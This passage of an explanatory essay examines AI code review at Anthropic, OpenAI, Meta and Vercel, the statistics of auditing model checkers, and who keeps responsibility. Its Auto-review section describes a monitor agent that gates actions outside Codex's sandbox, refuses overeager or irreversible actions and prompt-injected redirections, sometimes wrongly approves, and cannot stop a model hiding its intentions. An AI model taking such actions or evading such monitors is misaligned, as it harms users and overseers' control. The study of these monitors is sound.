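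The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. A change can therefore reach users when the only person who has looked at it is the engineer who asked for it. To measure how much human time it uses, the team tracks the median and 95th-percentile number of human approvals per pull request, the number of human comments, and how long a pull request waits for a person. It also tracks incidents and *reverts* (merged changes that the team later undoes), because a rise in these means people are spending the time they saved on repairs.

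From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts can rise even when the share falls. A team that reverts 20 of 1,000 changes, for example, would revert 24 of 2,000 if the share fell by 40%. Doubling output with about the same number of reverts is still a good result if most faults lead to reverts.

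Merged changes to Anthropic's main code base, which is separate from Claude Code's, grew even faster, from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. No company could hire reviewers fast enough to keep up. But model review is expensive at that volume, since an outside customer paying $20 a review would spend $600,000 a day.

In November 2026, Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). On the Claude Code team, an agent also commonly handles the work that follows a review, such as failed checks, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's changes, and has finished some of it by the time the pull request's author returns (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*). Customers can also let a feature called Claude Approvals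 approve routine changes under rules written in their repository, according to claudenewsjp (2026), a Japanese commentary on the launch. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had reserved approval for people.

### More than fifty rounds in one night

Blocking a merge until the AI reviewer has no more objections can create an endless loop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 review rounds overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

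The TrueNAS bug shows why reading the surrounding code can be useful. In a loop of review and repair, however, it can keep a change from ever finishing, because a large code base nearly always contains something else to report, and each repair adds new code to review. If every round had the 84% chance of a finding that Anthropic reported for large pull requests, a change would need about six rounds on average to get a clean review, and only 41% of changes would get one within three. The chance should fall as the author model fixes faults, unless the reviewer moves on to old code or the repairs introduce new faults.

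According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and returns the change to its author to rethink. That fits the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which rounds after the second added little. But the objections that remain at the cap may still be right. In paddo's own uncapped process, a change to refund code went through repeated rounds of review, and each found more bugs. Many were real, and some may have come from the previous round's fixes. Code that keeps producing real faults probably needs a simpler design, so asking the author to rethink it is better than a fourth round or an approval.

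The team also tests the reviewer. It turns every past incident into a test case, and it keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score goes up. These tests should prevent a new version from missing a fault that has already caused an incident, but they can't reveal a kind of fault that nobody has noticed yet.

### Why OpenAI's reviewer leaves some bugs unreported

OpenAI trained a dedicated reviewer as part of its Codex models and chose to have it report fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. The reason was practical, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain. Developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

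P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is wrong. C_saved is the cost the team avoids by catching the bug, C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong comment.

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes on a needless edit. A comment with a 60% chance of being right then saves an average of 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes, while one with a 20% chance loses 10 minutes. The team breaks even when one comment in three is right. If catching the bug would save ten hours instead of one, a comment is worth making when it has only a 4% chance of being right. A reviewer tuned for precision is therefore a sensible default for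 ordinary code but a poor choice for payment code. Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust the balance in their instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting as many as possible.

Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't tell how a change would affect the rest of the program. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems in recent changes to popular open-source projects but also raised many false alarms. Giving it the whole repository and letting it run code improved both precision and recall, and training it specifically for review improved the results further.

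OpenAI uses separate checkers for training its coding models and for reviewing live code, because false alarms are preferable to missed errors in training but not in live review. During training, a false alarm does little harm, and the checker can have extra information about what the task requires. A reviewer of live code often has to guess what the developer intended, and each wrong guess takes up a person's time.

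In use, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written on its own, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer works about as well on Codex's code as on people's. When they limited how many tokens the reviewer could spend, it found fewer of the known bugs in both kinds of code, but its performance dropped faster on Codex's. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed that code, so shared errors are a possible cause, though the test covered only bugs that people had already confirmed.

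The share of comments that authors act on is an imperfect measure of precision. An author may leave a real but minor problem for later, or accept a wrong comment because Codex offers to make the edit. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes thinking a comment was wrong, then finding after an hour's work that it was right. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to tell, since they did not maintain the code. The 52.7% is not comparable with the under 1% of findings that Anthropic's engineers marked as incorrect, because a developer who disagrees with a comment and ignores it without marking it lowers the first figure but doesn't change the second.

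### How Meta lets low-risk changes skip human review

In 2022, Meta required someone to review every change, "without exception" (Meta, 2022). By 2026, its developers were submitting 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and the average change that people merged had twice as many lines. Together, these increases meant roughly three times as much code per developer. People were reviewing a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and Meta responded to that backlog with RADAR.

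How much checking a change gets depends on where it came from, as Adams and colleagues describe.

| Source of the change | What it needs to merge without human review |
|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes mechanical edits | People approve the program once, and no model reads each change |
| A program that uses AI to make bulk edits | A low risk score and a model review for every change |
| An AI agent following a stored prompt for one type of edit | The same, plus a clean 60-day record for the prompt and a daily limit |
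| An engineer | An eligible author, no restricted files, a risk score in the lowest 5%, a model review and a stricter second stage |

To meet the 60-day requirement, a prompt must have enough merged changes to judge by and no production incidents, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected its changes. If two prompts make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks only that one. Daily limits of 10 to 2,000 changes restrict the damage a faulty prompt can do before someone notices. Meta permanently bars some prompts that have caused incidents.

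The risk score comes from a model trained to predict which changes will cause incidents. For AI-written changes, RADAR normally accepts the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the prompt has a strong record. A language model then reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Removing unused code, adding tests and correcting comments count as safe. A suspected bug, a security weakness or a major restructuring counts as a risk, and any risk sends the change to a person. The model must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

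RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed at one third of the rate for other changes, and those changes led to production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Both rates include about 204,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge. If none of those led to a revert or an incident, the rates for the changes it merged would be about half and one thirty-first of the rates for other changes, which is still much lower. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the RADAR paper's impossible "over 330%" reduction in closing time as a 3.3-fold speedup, or about 70% less time.

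Meta also relaxed the limit on the risk score from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues found no sign that this made merging less safe. But they give revert and incident rates only for all the changes together, so readers can't compare the rates before and after the switch.

### What the figures can and can't show

RADAR's changes would probably cause few incidents whoever reviewed them, because Meta selects them for being safe. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% account for the remaining 40%, so a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap in incidents, and the paper can't separate its effect from the quality of the model's review. It would be more relevant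 to compare RADAR with human reviewers on the same low-risk changes. A footnote comes closer to this than the headline figures do. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults, though they were the company's own staff judging in hindsight.

The Claude Code team compares its results with its own earlier results, and other things may have changed over the summer. claudenews suggests that the team may have become better at giving agents low-risk work, and that feature flags may keep failures from becoming visible. If an engineer switches off a faulty feature and then corrects it, the fault never counts as a revert. Smaller pull requests would also lower the share of changes that are reverted. If a faulty change is split into three and only one contains the fault, that share falls by two thirds, even though no fault has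 been prevented. Changes merged in September also had less time to fail than those merged in June, which would skew the comparison unless the team allowed for it.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* offers a better comparison. The company, which hosts websites, uses a classifier to identify low-risk changes and lets them merge without a reviewer. It reverted none of 671 such changes, compared with 2 of 513 low-risk changes that people did review. This is reassuring, but by Vercel's own calculation the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.39% it measured for reviewed ones. A trial would need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 0.39% revert rate. The comparison would also be biased if engineers asked for a review whenever a change worried them.

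The one rollback at Vercel that involved an incident reversed a change that a person had reviewed, approved and merged. The change altered how the site redirects visitors, and the classifier had rated it as high-risk.

The revert rate also counts only faults that somebody noticed. A change that crashes the application will probably be reverted within hours, while an export that omits a table's last row may go unnoticed for months. Moving review to models could even lower the revert rate by making subtle faults harder to notice, since fewer people read the code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that engineers may fix a fault without reverting the change or recording an incident. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests need a bug fix later, a measure that would include some of those cases, but gives no numbers.

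Three companies have dropped human review of routine changes at scale, and none has reported a rise in reverts. This is good enough evidence that dropping it does not quickly lead to visible disaster. All three also have extensive automatic tests and can undo a bad release quickly. addyo, in *Agentic Code Review*, warns that a hobby project with a dozen users and a ten-year-old business system have almost no constraints in common, and a company with few tests and slow releases should not expect Meta's results. There is hardly any evidence about high-risk code, because these companies still send it to people.

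### Does anyone need to understand the whole code base?

Wang writes that code review is meant both to find faults and to build a shared understanding of the code. A colleague who reads a fix to an export button, for example, also learns how exporting works and can help when it breaks. Reverts and incidents measure fault-finding much better than they measure shared understanding.

Trębacz considers the loss of understanding a more frightening risk than ordinary bugs, because subtle failures are harder to notice when people no longer know what their code is doing. Nobody on the Claude Code team understands all of its code, and the team doesn't think anyone needs to, because Claude can explain any part on request. Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that engineers used to look for the person who had written the code and now ask Claude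 first. New engineers ship code within their first week. People still review changes where their expertise matters, such as those involving security-sensitive code, legal risk or product design.

This answer has some merit. Few engineers ever understood all of a large code base, and the colleague who wrote a function three years ago may have left or forgotten why they wrote it. Claude can explain the code immediately, and people can test much of the explanation. If Claude says that the export function skips empty rows, an engineer can export a table with an empty row and check.

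claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, accepts that many teams manage with partial understanding but objects that managing without a full picture is different from never needing one. The same model writes the code and explains it, so a mistaken belief about the code could appear in both. The commentary points to an episode about closing issues, in which the model gave a neat answer that was wrong in a way that mattered to users. A test can expose a wrong account of what the code does, but not so easily a wrong account of why someone designed it that way. An engineer also needs some picture of the whole to know which question to ask.

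Another objection is that review by models loses the information a human reader's confusion provides. Allspaw (2026) makes this argument in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, a response to *The End of Code Review*. *The End of Code Review* divides review into finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping colleagues aware of changes, and argues that agents can do each of these more cheaply than people. Allspaw replies that when an experienced engineer says "I don't understand this", the confusion is itself a finding, because it means the code is too complex, its structure is wrong or its purpose is unclear. A model can process almost any code, so it doesn't produce this signal.

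A team could recover some of what Allspaw describes by asking a model to flag complicated code, but only people can report whether they can follow the code. How much their understanding matters depends on who will have to repair the code. If Claude can always do it, code that confuses engineers does little harm. But if an outage comes from something Claude has misunderstood, engineers will have to learn the system during the outage, when delays do the most damage.

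Engineers may lose little understanding when models review routine changes. Few learn much from reviewing the deletion of unused code, for example. Adams and colleagues looked at how knowledge spreads through review at Meta and judged the trade-off favourable so far, because the changes that RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They warn that the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more kinds of change.

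## How many human checks does it take to trust a checker?

A team that lets a model approve work can measure how often its approvals are wrong by having people recheck a random selection of approved work, called an *audit sample*. Suppose people recheck 300 approved changes and find no faults. If 1% of approved changes were faulty, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. In general, if n checks find no faults, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

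| Clean checks | Fault rate is probably below | Human time at 50 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 25,000 hours |

A small sample can easily miss a checker's mistakes. In the first section's example, about 7% of the work the checker accepted was faulty, yet a team that rechecked 30 of its approvals would find nothing wrong about one time in eight. If the team finds one fault in 300 checks, it can conclude only that the fault rate is below about 1.6%. Getting that limit back down to 1% takes about 475 checks with no second fault. The team should choose the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

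The number of human checks needed hardly depends on how much work the checker approves, so large companies can complete them sooner. Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day, so it could get 300 to check by sampling 1% of one day's work. A team that merges 100 changes a week and rechecks a quarter of them would need twelve weeks to reach 300, and by then it may have replaced the checker or the model that writes the changes. Testing a new checker on past incidents is quicker, but it covers only known kinds of fault.

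### Rare faults that do serious damage

A random sample contains few of the changes that could do the most harm. Suppose a checker approves 10,000 changes, 200 of which affect payment code. A random sample of 300 would include about 6 payment changes. If 10% of the payment changes were faulty, the sample would include none of the faulty ones about half the time.

The team can instead sample by risk, for example 100 of the payment changes and 200 of the others. Suppose people find 5 faults in the payment sample and 2 in the other. Combining the samples gives 7 faults in 300, or 2.3%, which is too high because payment changes make up a third of the sample but only 2% of the approved work. Weighting each group by its share of the approved work gives 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%. If a payment error costs $50,000 and any other error costs $500, the expected damage is $500,000 from the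 200 payment changes and $49,000 from the other 9,800.

For some code, an audit costs more than the reviews it would replace. In the earlier payment example, dropping human review paid off only if it added fewer than one missed error per 2,000 changes. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 6,000 checks that find no missed errors, which cost $360,000 at $60 each. Having people review all 200 payment changes costs $12,000.

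### Correcting many verdicts with a few human ones

To compare author models, a team needs to know how much of all their work is good, which an audit of approved work alone doesn't show. People can estimate this by judging a random sample of everything the checker judged. Suppose the checker passes 92% of 10,000 items. In a random sample of 400, it also passed 92%, but people passed only 86%. The checker's pass rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the work is 86%.

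This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) presented in a paper of that name. The formula is

corrected rate = checker's rate on all items − (checker's rate − people's rate on the shared items)

The checker's verdicts partly correct for an unlucky sample. Here they make no difference, and the result equals the people's own rate. But if the checker had passed 94% of the 10,000 items and 92% of the 400, the estimate would be 88%, because the 400 would have been slightly worse than the rest.

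The 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(D/n + C/N)

where n is the number of items people judged and N is the number the checker judged. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, D is the variance of the difference between the checker's verdict and the person's on the same item, and C is the variance of the checker's verdicts. Because N is large, D/n makes up nearly all of the margin. What counts is how often the checker and people disagree on individual items, even when the average gap stays at 6 points:

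| Verdicts on the 400 shared items | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Checker passes 24 that people fail | ±2.4 points |
| Checker passes 28 that people fail, and fails 4 that people pass | ±2.8 points |
| Checker passes 44 that people fail, and fails 20 that people pass | ±3.9 points |
| People's verdicts alone | ±3.4 points |

In the second case, even an unlimited number of further checker verdicts would reduce the margin only from 2.76 to 2.71 points. Halving the margin would take about four times as many human judgments. In the third case, using the checker makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it.

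The basic method assumes that the 400 items resemble the rest. In the second case, the checker passed 98.8% of the good work (t) and 50% of the bad work (f). If the next batch is harder and only 60% of it is good, the checker would pass about 79% of it at those rates. Subtracting the old 6 points would give an estimate of 73%, far above the true 60%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older correction that handles this kind of change:

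share of good work = (checker's pass rate − f) / (t − f)

For the new batch, the correction gives 60%, but it works only if t and f stay the same, and both can change when tasks get harder or the author model improves. It also needs enough examples of bad work to measure f, and the 400 items contain only 56. For a checker that passes 90% of good work, 30% of bad work and 30% of a batch overall, Lee and colleagues calculate that a margin of about 5 points takes roughly 200 human labels, split evenly between good and bad work. They also show that uncorrected scores understate the difference between weak and strong author models. With the same t and f, the raw pass rate is too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for better ones.

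### When a checker can at best halve the human work

The number of human labels a checker can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a minimum for the number of human reviews:

human reviews needed ≥ n* × (1 − ρ²)

Here n* is the number of human reviews that would give the same precision without a checker. If ρ² is 0.7 and n* is 200, people need to review 65 items when the checker judges 2,000. They would need to review at least 60 even if the checker judged many more. In the second case in the table of margins, ρ² is only about 0.39, so people would need to review at least 244 items to match the precision of 400 human reviews alone.

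*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the work of the model it judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels. The theorem also assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, the judge is right at least half the time, people label a random sample, and the estimate must be unbiased, meaning right on average.

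To see where the limit comes from, suppose the author model gets 90 of 100 items right and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. The judge is most informative if it reports all 10 faulty items and, by mistake, 10 sound ones. Then everything it passes is sound, but half of its reports are wrong, and only people can settle which. In this best case, 100 human labels are worth as much as 180 without the judge. If both models are right 99% of the time, the 100 labels are worth at most 198, and the value never exceeds 200. A high rate of agreement with people doesn't show that a judge saves labels, because a judge that accepts everything can also agree with them often.

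Shared errors lower the limit further. On questions with two possible answers, the author model may be right whenever the judge would be, and on some other questions too. Dorner and colleagues show that the judge's verdicts then help only as much as having at most 12.5% more human labels. When they measured real models on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the gain was usually well below a factor of two. In their main tests, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

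*The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, used GPT-4o mini as a judge and had 200 human labels. The judge often passed bad answers, so even a large number of its verdicts could not replace a modest amount of human labelling.

The limit applies to measuring quality, so a weak checker may still find many faults worth fixing. It also doesn't require people to check half of all work, because the 400 labels in the example would give nearly the same margin of error for a million items as for 10,000.

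### Ways around the limit

A checker that makes fewer mistakes than the author model can save more human labelling. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to show that if the checker makes ε times as many mistakes as the author model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. A checker that makes a quarter as many mistakes could therefore reduce it by a factor of up to eight. Checkers are most likely to have this advantage where checking work is easier than producing it, such as in software with good tests. Letting the checker give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat in their experiments, but the limit of two still holds for prediction-powered inference when the checker is no more accurate than the author model.

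People can also concentrate on items where the checker is likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show that the best way to do this on a fixed budget is to make the chance of sending an item to a person rise with the square root of the checker's expected squared error on it, and always send the most doubtful items. Every item needs some chance of selection. To keep the estimate unbiased, a correction counts ten times if the item had a 10% chance of selection and twice if it had a 50% chance.

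The gain depends on how unevenly the checker performs. In Kim's calculations, sampling different kinds of work at different rates reduced human reviews by up to 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for another, but by barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. When Dorner and colleagues divided multiple-choice questions into 57 subjects, the benefit of GPT-4's verdicts on two stronger models stayed below the factor of two in every subject. A team also needs additional human labels to find out where its checker is weak before it can set different sampling rates.

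The price of a model check matters if the team buys it only for the estimate. Assume a human review costs $60 and the disagreement rate is 8%, as in the second case. Under the formula of Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, people then judge 81% of the items when a model check costs $20, and 15% when it costs 72 cents. An expensive checker that often disagrees with people is hardly worth using for measurement. But if the checker already reviews everything for other reasons, its verdicts cost nothing extra.

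### Escalating when the checker is unsure

Besides measuring the checker, people's labels can help decide which of its verdicts to accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses labels this way with models that choose the better of two answers and escalate the cases in which their confidence is low.

The model's raw confidence is not reliable enough to use directly. Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement with people by accepting every GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 85%, but the accepted verdicts reached that target in only 1 of 1,000 trials. They improved the confidence estimate by having the model judge each pair up to five times, each time after seeing different examples of human choices, to simulate different people. Confidence is low when the simulated people disagree.

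They then set the threshold with about 500 human labels. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often people disagree with the verdicts above the threshold and calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 of the labelled cases and people disagree with 12, or 6%. With 90% confidence, the true rate is below about 8.8%, so the procedure continues. At a lower threshold, the judge accepts 300 cases and people disagree with 24, or 8%. The true rate could be as high as about 10.4%, so the procedure stops and keeps the last threshold that met the target.

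The method guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the accepted verdicts as a group agree with the human majority at least as often as the target requires. To save money, a cheap model judges first and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one. On chatbot answers with a target of 85%, this system met the target in 91.0% of trials. It accepted verdicts on 63.2% of the cases, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. The remaining 36.8% of cases would go to people. A method that used the observed rate without the safety margin met the target in only 54.4% of trials with GPT-4.

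An 85% target is far too low for payment code, and higher targets need more labels. To guarantee 99% agreement with the same 90% confidence, the judge would have to accept at least 230 labelled cases without a single disagreement. The guarantee is also an average, so accepted verdicts on payment code could be wrong much more often than the rest. It doesn't cover the quality of escalated work. Dorner and colleagues point out that comparisons between author models can be biased if the judge abstains more often on one model's work than on another's.

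The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change by setting the threshold on answers from some models and applying it to answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of trials, though it accepted slightly fewer verdicts. This is reassuring for a team that changes its author model, but the questions came from the same source throughout. A threshold set on small bug fixes might fail on database migrations, and the method would not detect the failure. An audit sample would reveal it if the sample included verdicts the checker was confident about, which people otherwise don't read.

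Several later methods build on this work. *SCOPE* (2026) also keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen level. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds the option of retrieving more evidence. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that has a high probability of containing the answer people would prefer. It then picks one answer if it can certify the choice, and otherwise escalates to a person, who has to read only the shortlist.

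### When the human labels are wrong

The cases that a judge escalates are also harder for people. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues, an average of 90.2% of people chose the majority answer on cases the judge accepted, and 81.5% did on cases it escalated. Experts disagree too. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

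Most of the methods above treat people's verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people agree or have settled their disagreements beforehand. If people miss faults, the estimates are too favourable. Suppose the people who judged the 400 items missed one fault in five and raised no false alarms. If they passed 86% of the work, only 82.5% of all the work would be good. If they found no faults in 300 checks, that would support a fault rate below 1.25% instead of 1%.

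When faults are rare, people's reports, like a model's, can contain more false alarms than real faults. The team should therefore confirm each reported fault, ideally with a failing test, before counting it against the checker. People should also audit the work without seeing the checker's verdict, since an approval could make them read less carefully.

Asking a second person to recheck the same items is often a poor use of time. If two people each miss a fifth of faults independently, together they miss 4%, and finding no faults in 300 items supports a fault rate below 1.04%. If they check different items, the same effort covers 600, and finding no faults supports a rate below about 0.63%. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, cite a similar result for comparisons, where labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones. The team still needs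 two people to check some of the same items to estimate how much people miss, though this won't reveal a kind of fault that everyone overlooks.

Sometimes people disagree and neither is wrong. If three of ten engineers find a function hard to follow, a majority vote records it as readable and discards the most useful information, which is that three of them had trouble. Li and colleagues therefore take the whole spread of human answers as the target. On three tasks about how sentences relate to each other, the votes of 32 models together reproduced that spread only about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. They estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise this to at most 4.0 people. If this result carries over to code, a team would learn about as much about its code's readability by asking four engineers as by asking any number of such models.

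## Which decisions and duties stay with people?

Suppose a coding agent rewrites an online shop's refund code. Someone has to state what counts as correct, such as what the shop owes a customer who returns half an order. Someone has to approve risky steps, such as letting the new code handle real money. Someone has to audit a share of the work that the checker accepted, and if the shop underpays 3,000 customers, someone has to answer to them for it. A model can take over more of some of these jobs than others. OpenAI already lets a model approve most of the risky steps its coding agents take, but a court that can fine a lawyer or a company for a bad result can't fine a model.

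### Stating what counts as correct

In October 2026, OpenAI presented a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. A committee of five outside experts spent several weeks examining it. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. In a statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues described their work as comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the version written for human readers.

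The experts found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Lean would have accepted a proof of either the weak theorem or the strong one. The experts also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, and no proof assistant checks attribution.

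This kind of review is slow. In early November, the committee hoped to release the Lean proof within a week, but another 1,147 pages would have to wait (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). Many people objected to the delay. On 25 November, the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed and listing the known problems. Douglas and colleagues still think a short check before release is valuable, but they want the physics community to set the policy.

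A larger release by OpenAI shows how easily readers can misunderstand the words "checked in Lean". In October, the company published 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A person has to read the Lean statement to notice this.

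Reading a statement can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in an AI-generated library. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. By far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

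That evidence is better than it sounds, because an error in a definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it can rule out only errors of that kind. An error that weakens the theorem, as in the Yang–Mills case, also makes it easier to prove, so the proof can succeed despite the mistake.

Software has the same weakness. Suppose the shop should refund the delivery charge when a customer returns a whole order, but nobody wrote that rule down. A model can ask about delivery charges, list the cases the rules leave open and draft an answer for each, but it can't learn from the code what the shop wants to promise its customers. Models can therefore help people a lot with this job, but a checker that also guesses the answer will approve whatever matches its guess.

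### Letting another agent give permission

Coding agents often need to act outside the *sandbox*, the restricted area where they may read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. Until April 2026, users of OpenAI's Codex either approved most of these actions by hand or switched the restrictions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent decides whether to allow an action based on the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect. This agent is meant to block actions that could do serious or lasting harm, such as deleting data or exposing secrets, but it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

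In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed permission. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, and stopped and prompted the user after the other 3. Without the reviewing agent, people would have had to review all 720 requests, which would take six hours at 30 seconds each.

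Trębacz and colleagues used real internal work at OpenAI to measure how often the reviewer interrupts work. They used mostly constructed cases to measure how well it catches dangerous actions, since seriously dangerous ones are rare in OpenAI's traffic.

| What OpenAI measured | Rate |
|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| All actions that went ahead, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
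| Overeager actions refused, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Actions refused when hostile text had tried to redirect the agent | 99.3% |
| Runs in a hard monitoring test in which the reviewer refused at least one action | 96.1% |

The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack. Across all kinds, the rate was 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed that the cases the reviewer let through weren't serious enough to block.

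A high approval rate means few interruptions, but it doesn't show that the approved actions were safe. If all seven refusals in the snapshot were justified, and the reviewer catches 90.3% of harmful actions in real use, then fewer than one harmful action gets through for every 10,000 actions the agents take. At a company whose agents take a million actions a day, that would still be about 75 harmful actions. Real cases may be easier or harder to recognize than the ones OpenAI constructed.

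OpenAI doesn't report how many of the same cases people would have caught, so the figures don't show whether the reviewing agent is safer than an attentive user. Many users weren't attentive, though. Trębacz and colleagues found that some turned the restrictions off in frustration, some wrote rules that let broad classes of commands run without approval, and some approved commands they didn't fully understand. A team at Google Cloud noticed that developers who faced constant small approval requests began to click "Approve" by reflex. A user who approved all 720 requests in the snapshot unread would have given the same answer as the reviewing agent 713 times, which may be why the habit forms.

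OpenAI's testers, both people and models, found cases in which the reviewing agent wrongly approved a command. The company was fixing these errors but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. It also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because that requires other kinds of monitoring.

So people still decide what agents may do, but they make more of those decisions in advance. They decide what the sandbox allows, what the security policy forbids and which actions no agent may approve. Google Cloud's team similarly replaced constant oversight with set boundaries. For the refund code, a person might let an agent run tests on invented customers all night but require a person's approval before it pays anyone. This uses people's attention better than answering 720 requests does, as long as whoever sets the boundary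 knows what the agent could do inside it.

### Do people still check after a model has approved?

A person who has the final say after a model check may rely on the model's verdict and stop looking. In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz reports that people there have begun to rely on it to verify code. They could come to assume that a thumbs-up means the code is safe to deploy, and lose scepticism that is still needed. Trębacz describes this effect as "not that prominent now". OpenAI tracks how often problems get through, but it can count only the problems somebody has noticed.

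Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind came closest to testing this directly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from realistic conversations, and careful human raters had already established the right answers. A separate AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was calculated as the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

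In the first round, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. The table uses the majority vote for each sentence, which was more accurate.

| Who gave the verdict | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 on which the AI was least confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
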